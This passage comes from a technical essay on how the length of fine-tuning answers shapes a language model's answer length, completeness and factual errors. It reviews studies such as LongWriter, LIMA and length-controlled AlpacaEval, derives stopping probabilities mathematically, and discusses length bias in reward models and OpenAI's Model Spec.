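The last pair is the most informative about the answers because both datasets use Alpaca's requests, one with answers from Davinci-003 and the other with answers from GPT-4. With GPT-4's answers, the win rate nearly tripled, while the MMLU score rose by less than two points. Better writing, greater length or both must explain the increase, and this comparison can't separate them. GPT-4 also judged the models, so it may have favoured answers written in its own style. When Wang and colleagues made the same kind of replacement in the Self-Instruct study, human judges found a much smaller improvement,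 though the data, model and scale were also different.

The two studies also disagree about Self-Instruct data. Human graders found GPT-3 much better when tuned on it than when tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, but GPT-4 gave the corresponding LLaMA models win rates of 5.0% and 4.2%. The 252 requests from the Self-Instruct study make up almost a third of the 805 in GPT-4's test, so the form of the test is a more likely reason for the disagreement than the choice of requests. The graders rated how good each answer was, whereas GPT-4 had to choose between each answer and one from a much stronger model. Two models can differ considerably and still both lose nearly every comparison of that kind, so win rates this low give little information about how weak models compare with each other. The base models also differed, and LLaMA may have gained less than GPT-3 did from examples written by GPT-3.

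Together, the pairs support the view that task datasets have at least two disadvantages as training data for an assistant, one in what they ask for and one in how they answer. To estimate the size of each reliably, researchers would need to change one feature at a time, for example by giving the same requests long and short answers of similar quality.

### Adding task data to other training data

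If assistant behaviour comes from tuning on task datasets, as is usually said, then removing those datasets from a larger mixture should produce a worse assistant. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this in *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took 20,000 examples each from P3 (the collection behind T0), Alpaca and CodeAlpaca, and tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on every combination of the three. The models then answered 1,180 requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers on eight qualities, each from 0 to 100.

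| Training data | 7B, mean of eight scores | 7B, completeness | 13B, mean of eight scores | 13B, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 45.8 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 28.2 |
| Alpaca | 60.6 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 47.6 |
| CodeAlpaca | 57.4 | 40.2 | 62.4 | 43.8 |
| Alpaca and P3 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| CodeAlpaca and P3 | 54.2 | 36.2 | 58.2 | 39.0 |
| Alpaca and CodeAlpaca | 61.2 | 48.2 | 65.6 | 51.4 |
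| All three | 59.6 | 47.2 | 61.4 | 47.0 |

Models trained on P3 alone scored by far the lowest. Adding P3 to any other data lowered the mean score by 1.6 to 4.2 points, even though the models still trained on all 20,000 examples from each of the other datasets. The origin story predicts instead that adding P3 would improve the assistant. The losses were small, however, so a moderate amount of task data did not undo what a model had learned from Alpaca.

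On the separate scores, the 7-billion-parameter P3 model nearly matched the Alpaca model for logical correctness (47.2 to 47.6) but was 19 points lower for completeness, as one would expect if its answers were correct but bare. GPT-4 also scored it lower for conciseness (68.6 to 81.6), which is odd if brevity was its main fault. Either the answers had other problems, or GPT-4's overall impression influenced all eight scores, so the completeness scores only suggest that the answers were too brief.

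Training on P3 also damaged the models' ability to write programs. The 13-billion-parameter base model solved 15.4% of programming problems on its first attempt, and the P3 model solved 0.3%. Adding CodeAlpaca raised this to 18.2%, above the base model's score. When used alone, P3 brought the largest improvement on multiple-choice tests, raising the average at 7 billion parameters from 54.6% to 58.2%. But adding P3 to Alpaca raised that average by less than 0.1 points at either size and made the answers to open-ended requests worse.

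*How Far Can Camels Go?* by Wang and colleagues reports a similar pattern. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Open Assistant data alone had a win rate of 58.1%, compared with 35.0% for one trained on a mixture of Open Assistant, Flan V2, CoT and Dolly. The added data outnumbered the Open Assistant examples by about six to one, which may be why the win rate fell more than in the study with P3. The benefits were also larger, with MMLU rising from 43.3% to 50.2% and school mathematics from 15.0% to 38.5%. Whether to include task data therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

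### A larger comparison from 2025

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, controlled the amount of data more strictly. They took 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and compared the effects on ten base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three of the datasets were the knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension parts of FLAN. The tests included ten benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and examination questions, and two sets of open-ended requests.

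Alpaca and UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, generally improved performance. The FLAN data reduced it on most tests except Natural Questions, which was also in the FLAN training data. FLAN did worse here than in the earlier studies, where it at least helped on multiple-choice tests. The three parts of FLAN contained only question answering and similar tasks, without the translation and summarisation that gave the original collection some of its longer answers. Newer base models may also have less to gain from FLAN.

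The study also casts some doubt on length as a general explanation. Harada and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the average length of a dataset's text and the improvement the dataset brought. LIMA, whose answers are much longer than Alpaca's, did not produce substantial gains compared with Alpaca or UltraChat. But since ten of the twelve tests were benchmarks, length could still matter a lot for open-ended requests.

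A better predictor was perplexity, a measure of how surprising the base model finds a text. For a dataset of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{base}}(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Datasets with lower perplexity tended to bring larger improvements. This fits the idea that fine-tuning works best when it brings out something the base model can already do. But it is a correlation across a small number of datasets, and perplexity, like the other features, can vary with subject, style and length.

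## How the length of training answers sets the length of a model's answers

Models trained on short answers tend to give short answers, but most of the comparisons so far changed the subject and style of the data as well as its length. The training loss gives a more direct reason to expect the length of training answers to affect the length of a model's answers, and several later experiments deliberately varied the length of the training answers.

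### The probability of stopping

At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token. Let $h_t$ be the probability of the end token at step $t$, given that the answer hasn't ended earlier. Let $N_t$ be the number of training targets that haven't ended before step $t$, and $d_t$ the number whose end token is at step $t$.

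Suppose for now that the model can't tell the targets apart and has to use the same $h_t$ for all of them. The loss then splits into a part about which word comes next and a part about whether to stop. The part about stopping at step $t$ is

$$-\,d_t \log h_t \;-\; (N_t - d_t)\log(1-h_t)$$

which is smallest when

$$h_t = \frac{d_t}{N_t}$$

Training therefore pushes the stopping probability towards the share of targets that end at that step, among those that have got that far. If we count the end token as part of the length $L$ and sample from the model's probabilities, the lengths of its answers follow

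$$P(L = n) = h_n \prod_{t<n} (1-h_t), \qquad P(L > n) = \prod_{t \le n} (1-h_t)$$

Suppose six of ten targets are 2 tokens long, three are 20 tokens long and one is 200. At step 2, six of the ten end, so the stopping probability is $h_2 = 0.6$. At step 20, three of the remaining four end, so $h_{20} = 0.75$. The last one ends at step 200, so $h_{200} = 1$, and the stopping probability is zero at every other step. The model gives a 20-token answer with probability $0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.3$, which is the share of 20-token targets in the training data. The probabilities match the shares for any set of lengths, because $1-h_t = N_{t+1}/N_t$ and the product for $P(L>n)$ reduces to $N_{n+1}/N_1$, the share of targets longer than $n$. A model that fits its training data perfectly but has no information about the request therefore reproduces the distribution of lengths in the data.

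### A constant stopping probability

If the stopping probability $h$ is the same at every step, the mean answer length is $1/h$ tokens, and the share of answers longer than $n$ tokens is $(1-h)^n$. In the comparison of twelve datasets used to tune LLaMA-13B, the mean target answer was 31.2 tokens long in Flan V2 and 357.8 in ShareGPT.

| | Mean of 31.2 tokens | Mean of 357.8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
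| Chance of stopping at each token | 3.2% | 0.28% |
| Median length, tokens | about 21 | about 248 |
| Answers longer than 50 tokens | 20% | 87% |
| Answers longer than 200 tokens | 0.15% | 57% |

A difference of about three percentage points per token decides whether an answer of 200 tokens is a rarity or the usual thing.

The calculation simplifies a lot. Real datasets mix very short targets with some long ones, so the mean is a poor guide to how many answers will be long. If 90% of the targets had 3 tokens and the other 10% averaged 285, the overall mean would still be 31.2, but about 5% of answers would pass 200 tokens instead of 0.15%.

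Models also rarely stop in the middle of a sentence, so the chance of stopping is concentrated where sentences end. With sentences of 20 tokens, the two constant rates correspond to about a 48% and a 5% chance of stopping after each sentence. If the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling, an end token with a 48% probability will often be chosen, but one with a 5% probability seldom will be, and the model may then continue long after the answer is complete.

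### Stopping depends on the request

The most important simplification is the assumption that the model can't tell targets apart. In practice the stopping probability depends on the request $x$ and on what the model has written so far:

$$h_t = p_\theta(\text{end} \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

A model trained on labels and summaries can learn to stop after one word when a prompt calls for a label and to continue when it calls for a summary. In that case, the default length of its response to a new request depends on which training requests the new one resembles, not on the average length across the whole dataset. Most task collections contain nothing very similar to a request for dinner ideas. Such a request probably resembles a trivia question more than a translation, and the targets for trivia questions are a few words long.

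On this account, the wording of templates could affect the length of a model's answers. If a template specifies a one-word answer, or lists the permitted answers as FLAN's classification prompts did, the model can associate stopping early with that feature of the prompt. If the template contains only a question and the target is a bare "yes", the model can only associate stopping early with being asked a question. The one-word answers from T0++ would fit this explanation, but there are too few of them to establish it.

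DiffusionGemma can predict early in its drafting how long its answer to a prompt will be. It drafts many positions of a text at once, refines them over several steps, and fills the positions after the end of its answer with padding tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that when the model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, after one step it predicted padding with near certainty at every position beyond 55. The final answer had 50 tokens. The probability of padding at position $i$ can be used to estimate the chance that the answer has ended by then, and the expected length calculated from these estimates followed the number of sentences requested. A model that writes one token at a time doesn't openly produce such a forecast, so this is an analogy rather than direct evidence about FLAN or T0.

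### FLAN's limit of 256 tokens

Wei and colleagues limited targets to 256 tokens, and the effect of this limit depends on whether longer targets still had an end token after they were shortened. They mention an end-of-sequence token that separates inputs from targets when several examples share one sequence, but they don't say whether each shortened target kept its own.

If the software removed the end token along with the surplus text, a shortened target would have trained the model only up to token 256. The stopping probabilities up to that point would be unaffected, but the model would have had no training on later positions. If the software put an end token at the cut, every target that reached the limit would have appeared to end there, and the model would have learned to stop at around that length, even in mid-sentence.

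For task data, the choice probably made little difference. If the stopping probability is constant and targets average 31.2 tokens, only about 0.02% of them would exceed the limit. The share would be about 4% for the mixture of very short and long targets above, and 49% with ShareGPT's mean. The 31.2-token mean comes from Flan V2, a later collection, so the share in the original FLAN data may differ. If FLAN's answers were short, the length of the answers in its datasets was more likely the main cause than the limit.

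### Training on longer answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers among Alpaca's 52,000. For comparison, they tuned the same model on all of Alpaca, on LIMA, and on AlpaGasus, which here means the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highest. They then measured each model's answers to 1,030 new requests.

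Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, made similar measurements with the same base model and 800 requests. One of their datasets, LIMA-Simple, contains LIMA's requests with answers that GPT-4 shortened.

| Study | Training data | Mean training answer | Mean answer from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (tokens) | Alpaca | 51.4 | 86.1 |
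| | AlpaGasus | 63.7 | 99.7 |
| | Longest 1,000 from Alpaca | 256.8 | 225.1 |
| | LIMA | 531.3 | 212.2 |
| Ghosh and colleagues (probably characters) | Alpaca | 270 | 417 |
| | Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| | LIMA-Simple | 523 | 542 |
| | LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |

(Ghosh and colleagues label their figures as tokens. But their count for Alpaca is about five times the one from Zhao and colleagues, which is what one would expect if they had counted characters.)

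Models trained on longer answers generally wrote longer outputs, but not in proportion. LIMA's answers are about ten times as long as Alpaca's, but the model tuned on LIMA wrote only about two and a half times as much. Models trained on short answers wrote more than their training average, and models trained on long ones wrote much less. This makes sense if the point at which a model stops depends on the request. Much of LIMA's length comes from its wikiHow articles, and few of the test requests call for such an article. The models may also have kept some of what the base model learned about how long different kinds of text are.

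LIMA and LIMA-Simple provide the cleanest comparison in the table because they use the same requests. Shortening the training answers to about a fifth of their length cut the model's answers by more than half. GPT-4's rewriting will have changed the wording too, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the drop. The longest 1,000 Alpaca examples, by contrast, also differ from the rest in their requests, because some requests need longer answers than others.

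Fine-tuning can also make answers longer. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models mostly wrote longer outputs than their base models across several kinds of task, and that uncertainty about when they would stop could increase. Whether answers get longer or shorter presumably depends on the training data.

### Better answers, or just longer ones?

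The model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples beat the model trained on all of Alpaca in 72.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, lost 15.2% and tied the rest. People told to ignore length preferred the first model's answers in 71.0% of 425 judgements. That model also beat LIMA's by 46.3% to 28.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, although the two models' answers had almost the same average length.

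Zhao and colleagues checked in two ways whether length explained these results. With Llama-2-7B, they blocked the end token until after the 150th token. With Mistral-7B, they used prompts to control length, for example asking the Alpaca model for a certain number of paragraphs. No prompt they tried worked with Llama-2-7B, so its default length seems to have been hard to change by asking. The table gives GPT-4's judgements, listing first the wins for the model trained on the longest answers.

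| Base model | Compared with | Wins and losses, normal lengths, % | Method of matching | Mean lengths after matching, tokens | Wins and losses after matching, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 72.4 and 15.2 | End token blocked | 202 and 199 | 66.3 and 17.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | AlpaGasus | 67.7 and 15.8 | End token blocked | 202 and 153 | 57.0 and 23.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 78.8 and 9.5 | Prompts | 184 and 197 | 56.3 and 23.2 |
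| Mistral-7B | AlpaGasus | 67.4 and 14.5 | Prompts | 158 and 143 | 45.4 and 32.0 |

Zhao and colleagues consider their checks conclusive evidence that the judges' bias towards long answers doesn't explain the results. That seems too strong. Blocking the end token is not a fair way to lengthen an answer, because it forces the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped, and the extra text is likely to be padding. The test does show that extra tokens alone don't make GPT-4 prefer an answer. A prompt that asks for more paragraphs lets the model write a fuller answer from the start. When they matched lengths in this way, the lead over Alpaca fell from 69 points to 33, and the lead over AlpaGasus fell from 53 to 13. Length, or the fuller content that comes with it, therefore accounts for a good part of the preference, but not all of it.

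Training on a few long answers also gives a model few examples of stopping. Each answer contains one end token however long it is, so 1,000 answers provide only 1,000 examples. For one of the team's models, doubling the limit on generated text raised the average length from 1,801 to 2,478 in the benchmark's units, while the win rate moved from 7.88% to 7.83%. Some answers must therefore have been reaching the old limit without ending. When the team followed a model through repeated passes over the data, its answers became shorter after the early stage of training while its win rate rose. The model may still have been learning to stop. Hewitt and colleagues had to use a hand-written rule to correct an untuned model's failure to stop.

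### The longest answer a model will write

A model's average answer length can hide a firm upper limit. In 2024, several leading models could take in 100,000 tokens but seldom wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the fine-tuning data caused this limit. They made three training sets from 180,000 chat examples by removing answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. They then tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on each set and asked the tuned models for texts of up to 4,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire.

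The longest outputs reached about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 1,000-word limit kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word limit kept 99.9%, so the two training sets differed by only about 3,400 examples. Adding those examples doubled the model's maximum output length. The base model had read much longer texts in pre-training, but that evidently wasn't enough to make it write longer outputs.

No targets continue past the end of the longest one, so $N_t$ is zero there and the data don't determine $h_t$. The model has to extrapolate, and it seems to stop not far beyond the length of the longest answers it was trained on.

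Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples with answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words, which GPT-4o had produced by planning each text and writing it one paragraph at a time. After tuning, the model could write 10,000 to 20,000 words. The scores in the table measure how closely the outputs matched the requested length. An exact match scores 100, and an output that is more than four times or less than a third of the requested length scores 0.

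| Training data | Under 500 words | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data only | 83.8 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 0 |
| With 6,000 long answers written by GPT-4o | 83.9 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| With 6,000 long texts from pre-training data | 80.1 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 0 |

Training on the long examples greatly changed how the model responded to requests for long texts, but left its response to requests for short ones almost unchanged. This is strong evidence that a model learns different stopping probabilities for different requests. Because every request in the test stated a number of words, the result is weaker evidence about the length a model defaults to when a request doesn't specify one.

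For the data in the last row, a language model wrote instructions to fit existing long texts. Training on these pairs didn't help at all. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the untidy texts, many of which came from web pages, and to instructions that didn't resemble real requests. If they are right about the instructions, the model did learn to write at length, but only for prompts unlike those people write.

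The general method can work, however. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) also used a language model to write instructions for human-written documents. Its models outperformed Flan-T5 and Alpaca by a large margin on tasks such as writing stories and recipes and answering questions at length. But these tasks didn't require texts of thousands of words, and Flan-T5 is much easier to beat at them than a model already trained on chat data.

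*LongWriter* also points to a technical choice that affects length. Some training software averages the loss within each example first and then across examples. In an answer of $n$ tokens, each token then has a weight of $1/n$, so the end tokens of short answers count for more. Suppose half the targets have 10 tokens and half have 1,000, and the model can't tell which kind it is dealing with. Half of them end at step 10, but the fitted stopping probability there is

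$$h_{10} = \frac{1/10}{1/10 + 1/1000} \approx 0.99$$

instead of 0.5. Bai and colleagues found that averaging in this way gave worse results on long outputs, and they averaged over all target tokens instead. Two teams could train on the same data and get different default lengths for this reason alone.

### Counting the request in the loss

Short targets also give the model little to learn from. When the target is a label and an end token, the loss covers only two tokens, which the model can soon memorise. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried computing the loss on the request as well as the answer, leaving out only fixed formatting tokens, such as those that mark the user's turn.

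They tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets. Three of these, named after the benchmarks MMLU, TyDi QA and BIG-Bench Hard, contain examples that an earlier method had selected from Flan V2 and Dolly. The table shows five of the datasets. The win rates are against an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last two columns give an average score for school mathematics and programming, on which the untuned model scored 13.3.

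| Training data | Wins, usual loss, % | Wins, loss on request too, % | Maths and code, usual loss | Maths and code, loss on request too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 33.1 | 32.9 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| 9,229 examples from Dolly | 21.5 | 30.8 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Selected, MMLU | 4.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Selected, TyDi QA | 5.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Selected, BIG-Bench Hard | 36.2 | 44.2 | 6.9 | 13.6 |

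The win rate about doubled for two of the datasets with long requests and brief answers, and didn't change for LIMA. Shi and colleagues think that models trained on brief outputs overfit, and that training them to predict the request as well limits this. In support, they report that their method gave a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new instruction data.

The change doesn't alter where the end token belongs, as long as that token still counts as part of the answer. The best value of $h_t$ is the same as before, so the improvement probably doesn't come from teaching the model a new length. The improvement suggests that overfitting is part of the problem with short-answer data. It can't be the whole problem, because 9.8% is still far below the 33.1% that LIMA achieved with a thirteenth of the examples.

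The model trained on the dataset selected for BIG-Bench Hard had a higher win rate than LIMA's, which seems to contradict the idea that brief targets make a poor assistant. But with the usual loss, its scores on the five other groups of benchmarks were all within 0.2 points of the untuned model's, while the other tuned models' scores changed by several points on some of them. That row of results may contain an error, so it is weak evidence against the idea.

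### When a short answer is complete

A longer answer isn't necessarily a more complete one. Let $R$ be the set of things a request needs and $A$ the set of things the answer correctly provides. Completeness is then

$$c = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

and length doesn't appear in it. If the request needs one fact, one word can score 1. Some answers from the models that Ghosh and colleagues tuned, along with two invented ones, show how far the two can come apart.

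| Request | Answer | Long? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dog breed is smallest? | "Chihuahua" (invented) | No | Yes |
| The same | A list of nine breeds, including Labrador retrievers, without naming the smallest | Longer | No |
| What is Kevlar made of? | A synthetic fibre, followed by a list of its uses that repeats over and over | Yes | No |
| An exercise routine for Monday to Sunday with a rest day | Monday's exercises, repeated, with no other day | Yes | No |
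| A five-day tour of Switzerland | "Visit Lucerne and Zermatt" (invented) | No | No |

The one-word answers in a task dataset are often complete. For example, "yes" is enough to answer whether a review is favourable. They become harmful when a model trained on them also gives short answers to requests that need more. A five-day tour itinerary with 40 tokens for each day takes 200 tokens. If a model had the same chance of stopping after every token, and its answers averaged 31.2 tokens, only 0.15% of them would reach that length. A real model would do better, because writing "Day 1" makes it more likely to go on to a second day. But it might never write "Day 1" if its training answers were all a phrase long.

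Length improves completeness until the answer has everything the request needs. Extra length then adds nothing to $c$ and may do harm. In the Kevlar answer, the model has nothing left to add, but its probability of stopping is very low. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) reports the same fault on a larger scale. Fine-tuning on long texts greatly increased the length of outputs, but the tuned LLaMA model repeated itself fairly often. These outputs would still count as a success if they were judged only by word count.

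A well-tuned model should therefore match the length of its answers to what each request needs. Zhao and colleagues report that their models still summarised effectively, a task where concise answers are better, even though the models were trained only on long answers. Most of these studies measured preferences, ratings or adherence to a requested length. None of these measures involves checking an answer against a list of what the request required, so there is weaker evidence for claims about completeness than for claims about length.

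### Reasoning that never gets written

For some requests, a short answer is more likely to be wrong as well as less informative. A model that writes out its working can use each step as context for the next. With $r$ as a possible chain of steps and $a$ as the final answer,

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

when the model writes the steps first. A model that begins with the answer has to get it right without them.

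The OPT-IML results suggested that training on bare answers teaches a model to leave out its reasoning as well as to stop early. Blocking the end token, as Zhao and colleagues did, would make the model continue but wouldn't bring the reasoning back, because the extra text would come after the answer and could at best justify it.

The results from Shi and colleagues loosely fit the idea that training on short answers harms reasoning. With the usual loss, the mathematics and programming score fell below the untuned model's 13.3 after training on every dataset except LIMA, which has the longest answers. But the datasets also differ in subject, and adding the request to the loss recovered at least most of the lost points, although the answers stayed just as short. Short answers may harm reasoning less when the model doesn't overfit to them. A better test would be to train on the same problems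 with and without the working, and keep everything else the same.

### Invented facts in longer answers

Training on longer answers can make a model's answers longer, which gives them more chances for error even if the model is equally reliable in every statement. If each statement is correct with probability $q$ and the errors are independent, an answer with $k$ statements is free of errors with probability $q^k$. At $q = 0.95$, that is 95% for one statement and about 60% for ten.

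Ghosh and colleagues argue that a model trained on long answers will keep writing after it runs out of knowledge. Their model tuned on LIMA often started with correct information and then made things up. Asked how the US states got their names, it correctly traced Washington to George Washington, but then said Idaho was named after the Idaho potato. Its answer continued as far as Guam and stopped mid-sentence.

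Four expert evaluators compared this model's answers with those of the model tuned on LIMA-Simple, which has shortened training answers, and found invented facts less often in the LIMA-Simple model's answers. GPT-4 also rated the LIMA-Simple model higher for accuracy and helpfulness, though that model's answers could lack depth. Because the requests were the same, the difference probably came from the length and detail of the training answers. The LIMA-Simple model still made errors, such as its brief but incorrect account of the state names.

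Some invented facts have nothing to do with length. A single sentence from a model tuned on Dolly dated Suetonius's *The Twelve Caesars* to around 100 BC, about two centuries too early. One of the model's training examples gave that date for the birth of Julius Caesar. The evaluators attributed 87% of 1,000 invented phrases from fully fine-tuned models to training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and changes the model less. These attributions depend on the evaluators' judgement, and a model that lacked the right date might have invented another wrong one without that training example.

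Ghosh and colleagues recommend matching the detail of training answers to what the model already knows. This is sensible but hard to do for a whole dataset, because the same model may write three accurate paragraphs about Superman but only one accurate sentence about Kevlar.

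## Answer length after preference training and in current assistants

The length of the answers used in supervised training affects when a tuned model stops writing, but most assistants then go through preference training, which can change answer length again. With InstructGPT's method, if the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, training makes the model less likely to stop early, even if it never sees a longer example.

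### How preference training changes length

The supervised model still matters at this stage, because developers usually penalise the new model for moving too far from it. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, training tries to maximise the average of $R(x,y)$, the reward model's score, minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ is the supervised model it started from, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the difference between them. If training reached the exact optimum, each answer would have a probability proportional to

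$$\pi_{\text{sup}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to give a certain short answer and a certain long one, and the reward model scores the long one 0.1 higher. The optimal policy is then about 12 times as likely to give the long answer as the short one when $\lambda = 0.04$, but only about 2.3 times as likely when $\lambda = 0.12$. A small difference in reward can therefore have a large effect on length, and a stronger penalty keeps lengths closer to those of the supervised model.

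In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from preference training comes from longer answers. They started from supervised versions of Llama-7B and used three preference datasets, with $\lambda = 0.04$ in the main runs.

| Requests | Source of the preferences | Mean length before, tokens | Mean length after, tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
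|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, questions needing long answers | Human labels | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack, technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated by a model | 59 | 94 | 27% |

To calculate the last column, the team grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. The 2% figure for WebGPT is shaky because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With $\lambda = 0.12$, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit before preference training, so it had less room to gain reward by writing more.

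The WebGPT and RLCD runs started from the same supervised model, whose default answer length already depended on the kind of request. Preference training then added an average of 130 tokens per answer in the WebGPT run and 35 in the RLCD run.

The team next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was between 120 and 250 tokens. Language models imitating human raters compared the trained models' answers with the supervised model's. The models trained only for length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The models trained with a normal reward model won 58%, 58% and 63% respectively.

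Another comparison is evidence that the judges did not simply prefer more words. When the team took the longest of eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The length-trained model won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, so training for length must have changed the content as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model lengthens its answers with more descriptive writing instead.

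They trace most of the bias to the reward models, which turned a weak tendency in people's choices into a strong one. In the preference data, the longer answer was preferred only 56% to 63% of the time, but the reward models' scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most training examples, and their confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even where it was the wrong choice.

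Preference training doesn't have to lengthen answers. When the Stack data was balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the supervised model's answers did, and judges preferred them to the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time. The same method failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Rescaling the rewards worked better there, cutting the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time.

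The study used small models and simulated raters, so its percentages may not carry over to large commercial assistants. Its judges may themselves favour longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Correcting a model judge for length

AlpacaEval, a widely used test with 805 requests, shows how large that bias can be. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. The rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise but keep all the necessary information.

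Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which for one model against the fixed baseline has the form

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length on a given request, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across requests, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions with $\Delta$ set to zero.

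Here is an invented example with 800 requests, all equally difficult.

| Model's answer compared with the baseline's | Requests | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 600 characters longer | 400 | 255 | 64% |
| All | 800 | 415 | 52% |

The standard deviation $s$ is 300 characters. The first row gives $\theta = \log(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$. In the second row, $\Delta/s = 2$ and $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$, so a win rate of 64% requires $\phi \approx 1$. With $\Delta = 0$ for every request, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. Under the regression, longer answers account for the model's slight lead over the baseline, a win rate of 52%.

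On the real data, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 model with fairly short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, while several open models with long answers fell. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people put their own requests to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance.

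The regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail. If a longer answer wins because it includes detail the request required, the correction removes the credit for that too. After correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored eight points below its ordinary ones, perhaps because they left out something useful or because the correction was too weak.

A corrected score is also an estimate about answers the model never wrote, so it can be manipulated. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's poor answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%.

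### Developers' stated defaults and settings

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in May 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the defaults. This leaves a lot to judgement, and the first version of the *Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a request for code that could call for either a chatty explanation or just a runnable program.

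The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bases the choice on who or what will use the output. The assistant should assume that it is talking to a person unless there are signs that a program will process its answer. In one example, a developer asks for a web form "with no markdown formatting", and the assistant should return only the code because the developer may insert it straight into a file. Without those words, the assistant should add a friendly opening and put the code in a formatted block.

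T0's training targets are bare answers with no added text, which is close to what OpenAI wants when a program will read the output. But a model trained mainly on such targets would tend to answer too briefly in conversation.

Under the same document's guidance on completeness, an assistant asked for a one-word answer should usually give the best answer that fits. It should leave out inessential details it isn't sure of, which would also reduce the invented facts that can come with longer answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August 2026 revision and mention no change to the rules on length.

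A published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the spec a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards, and they introduce tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

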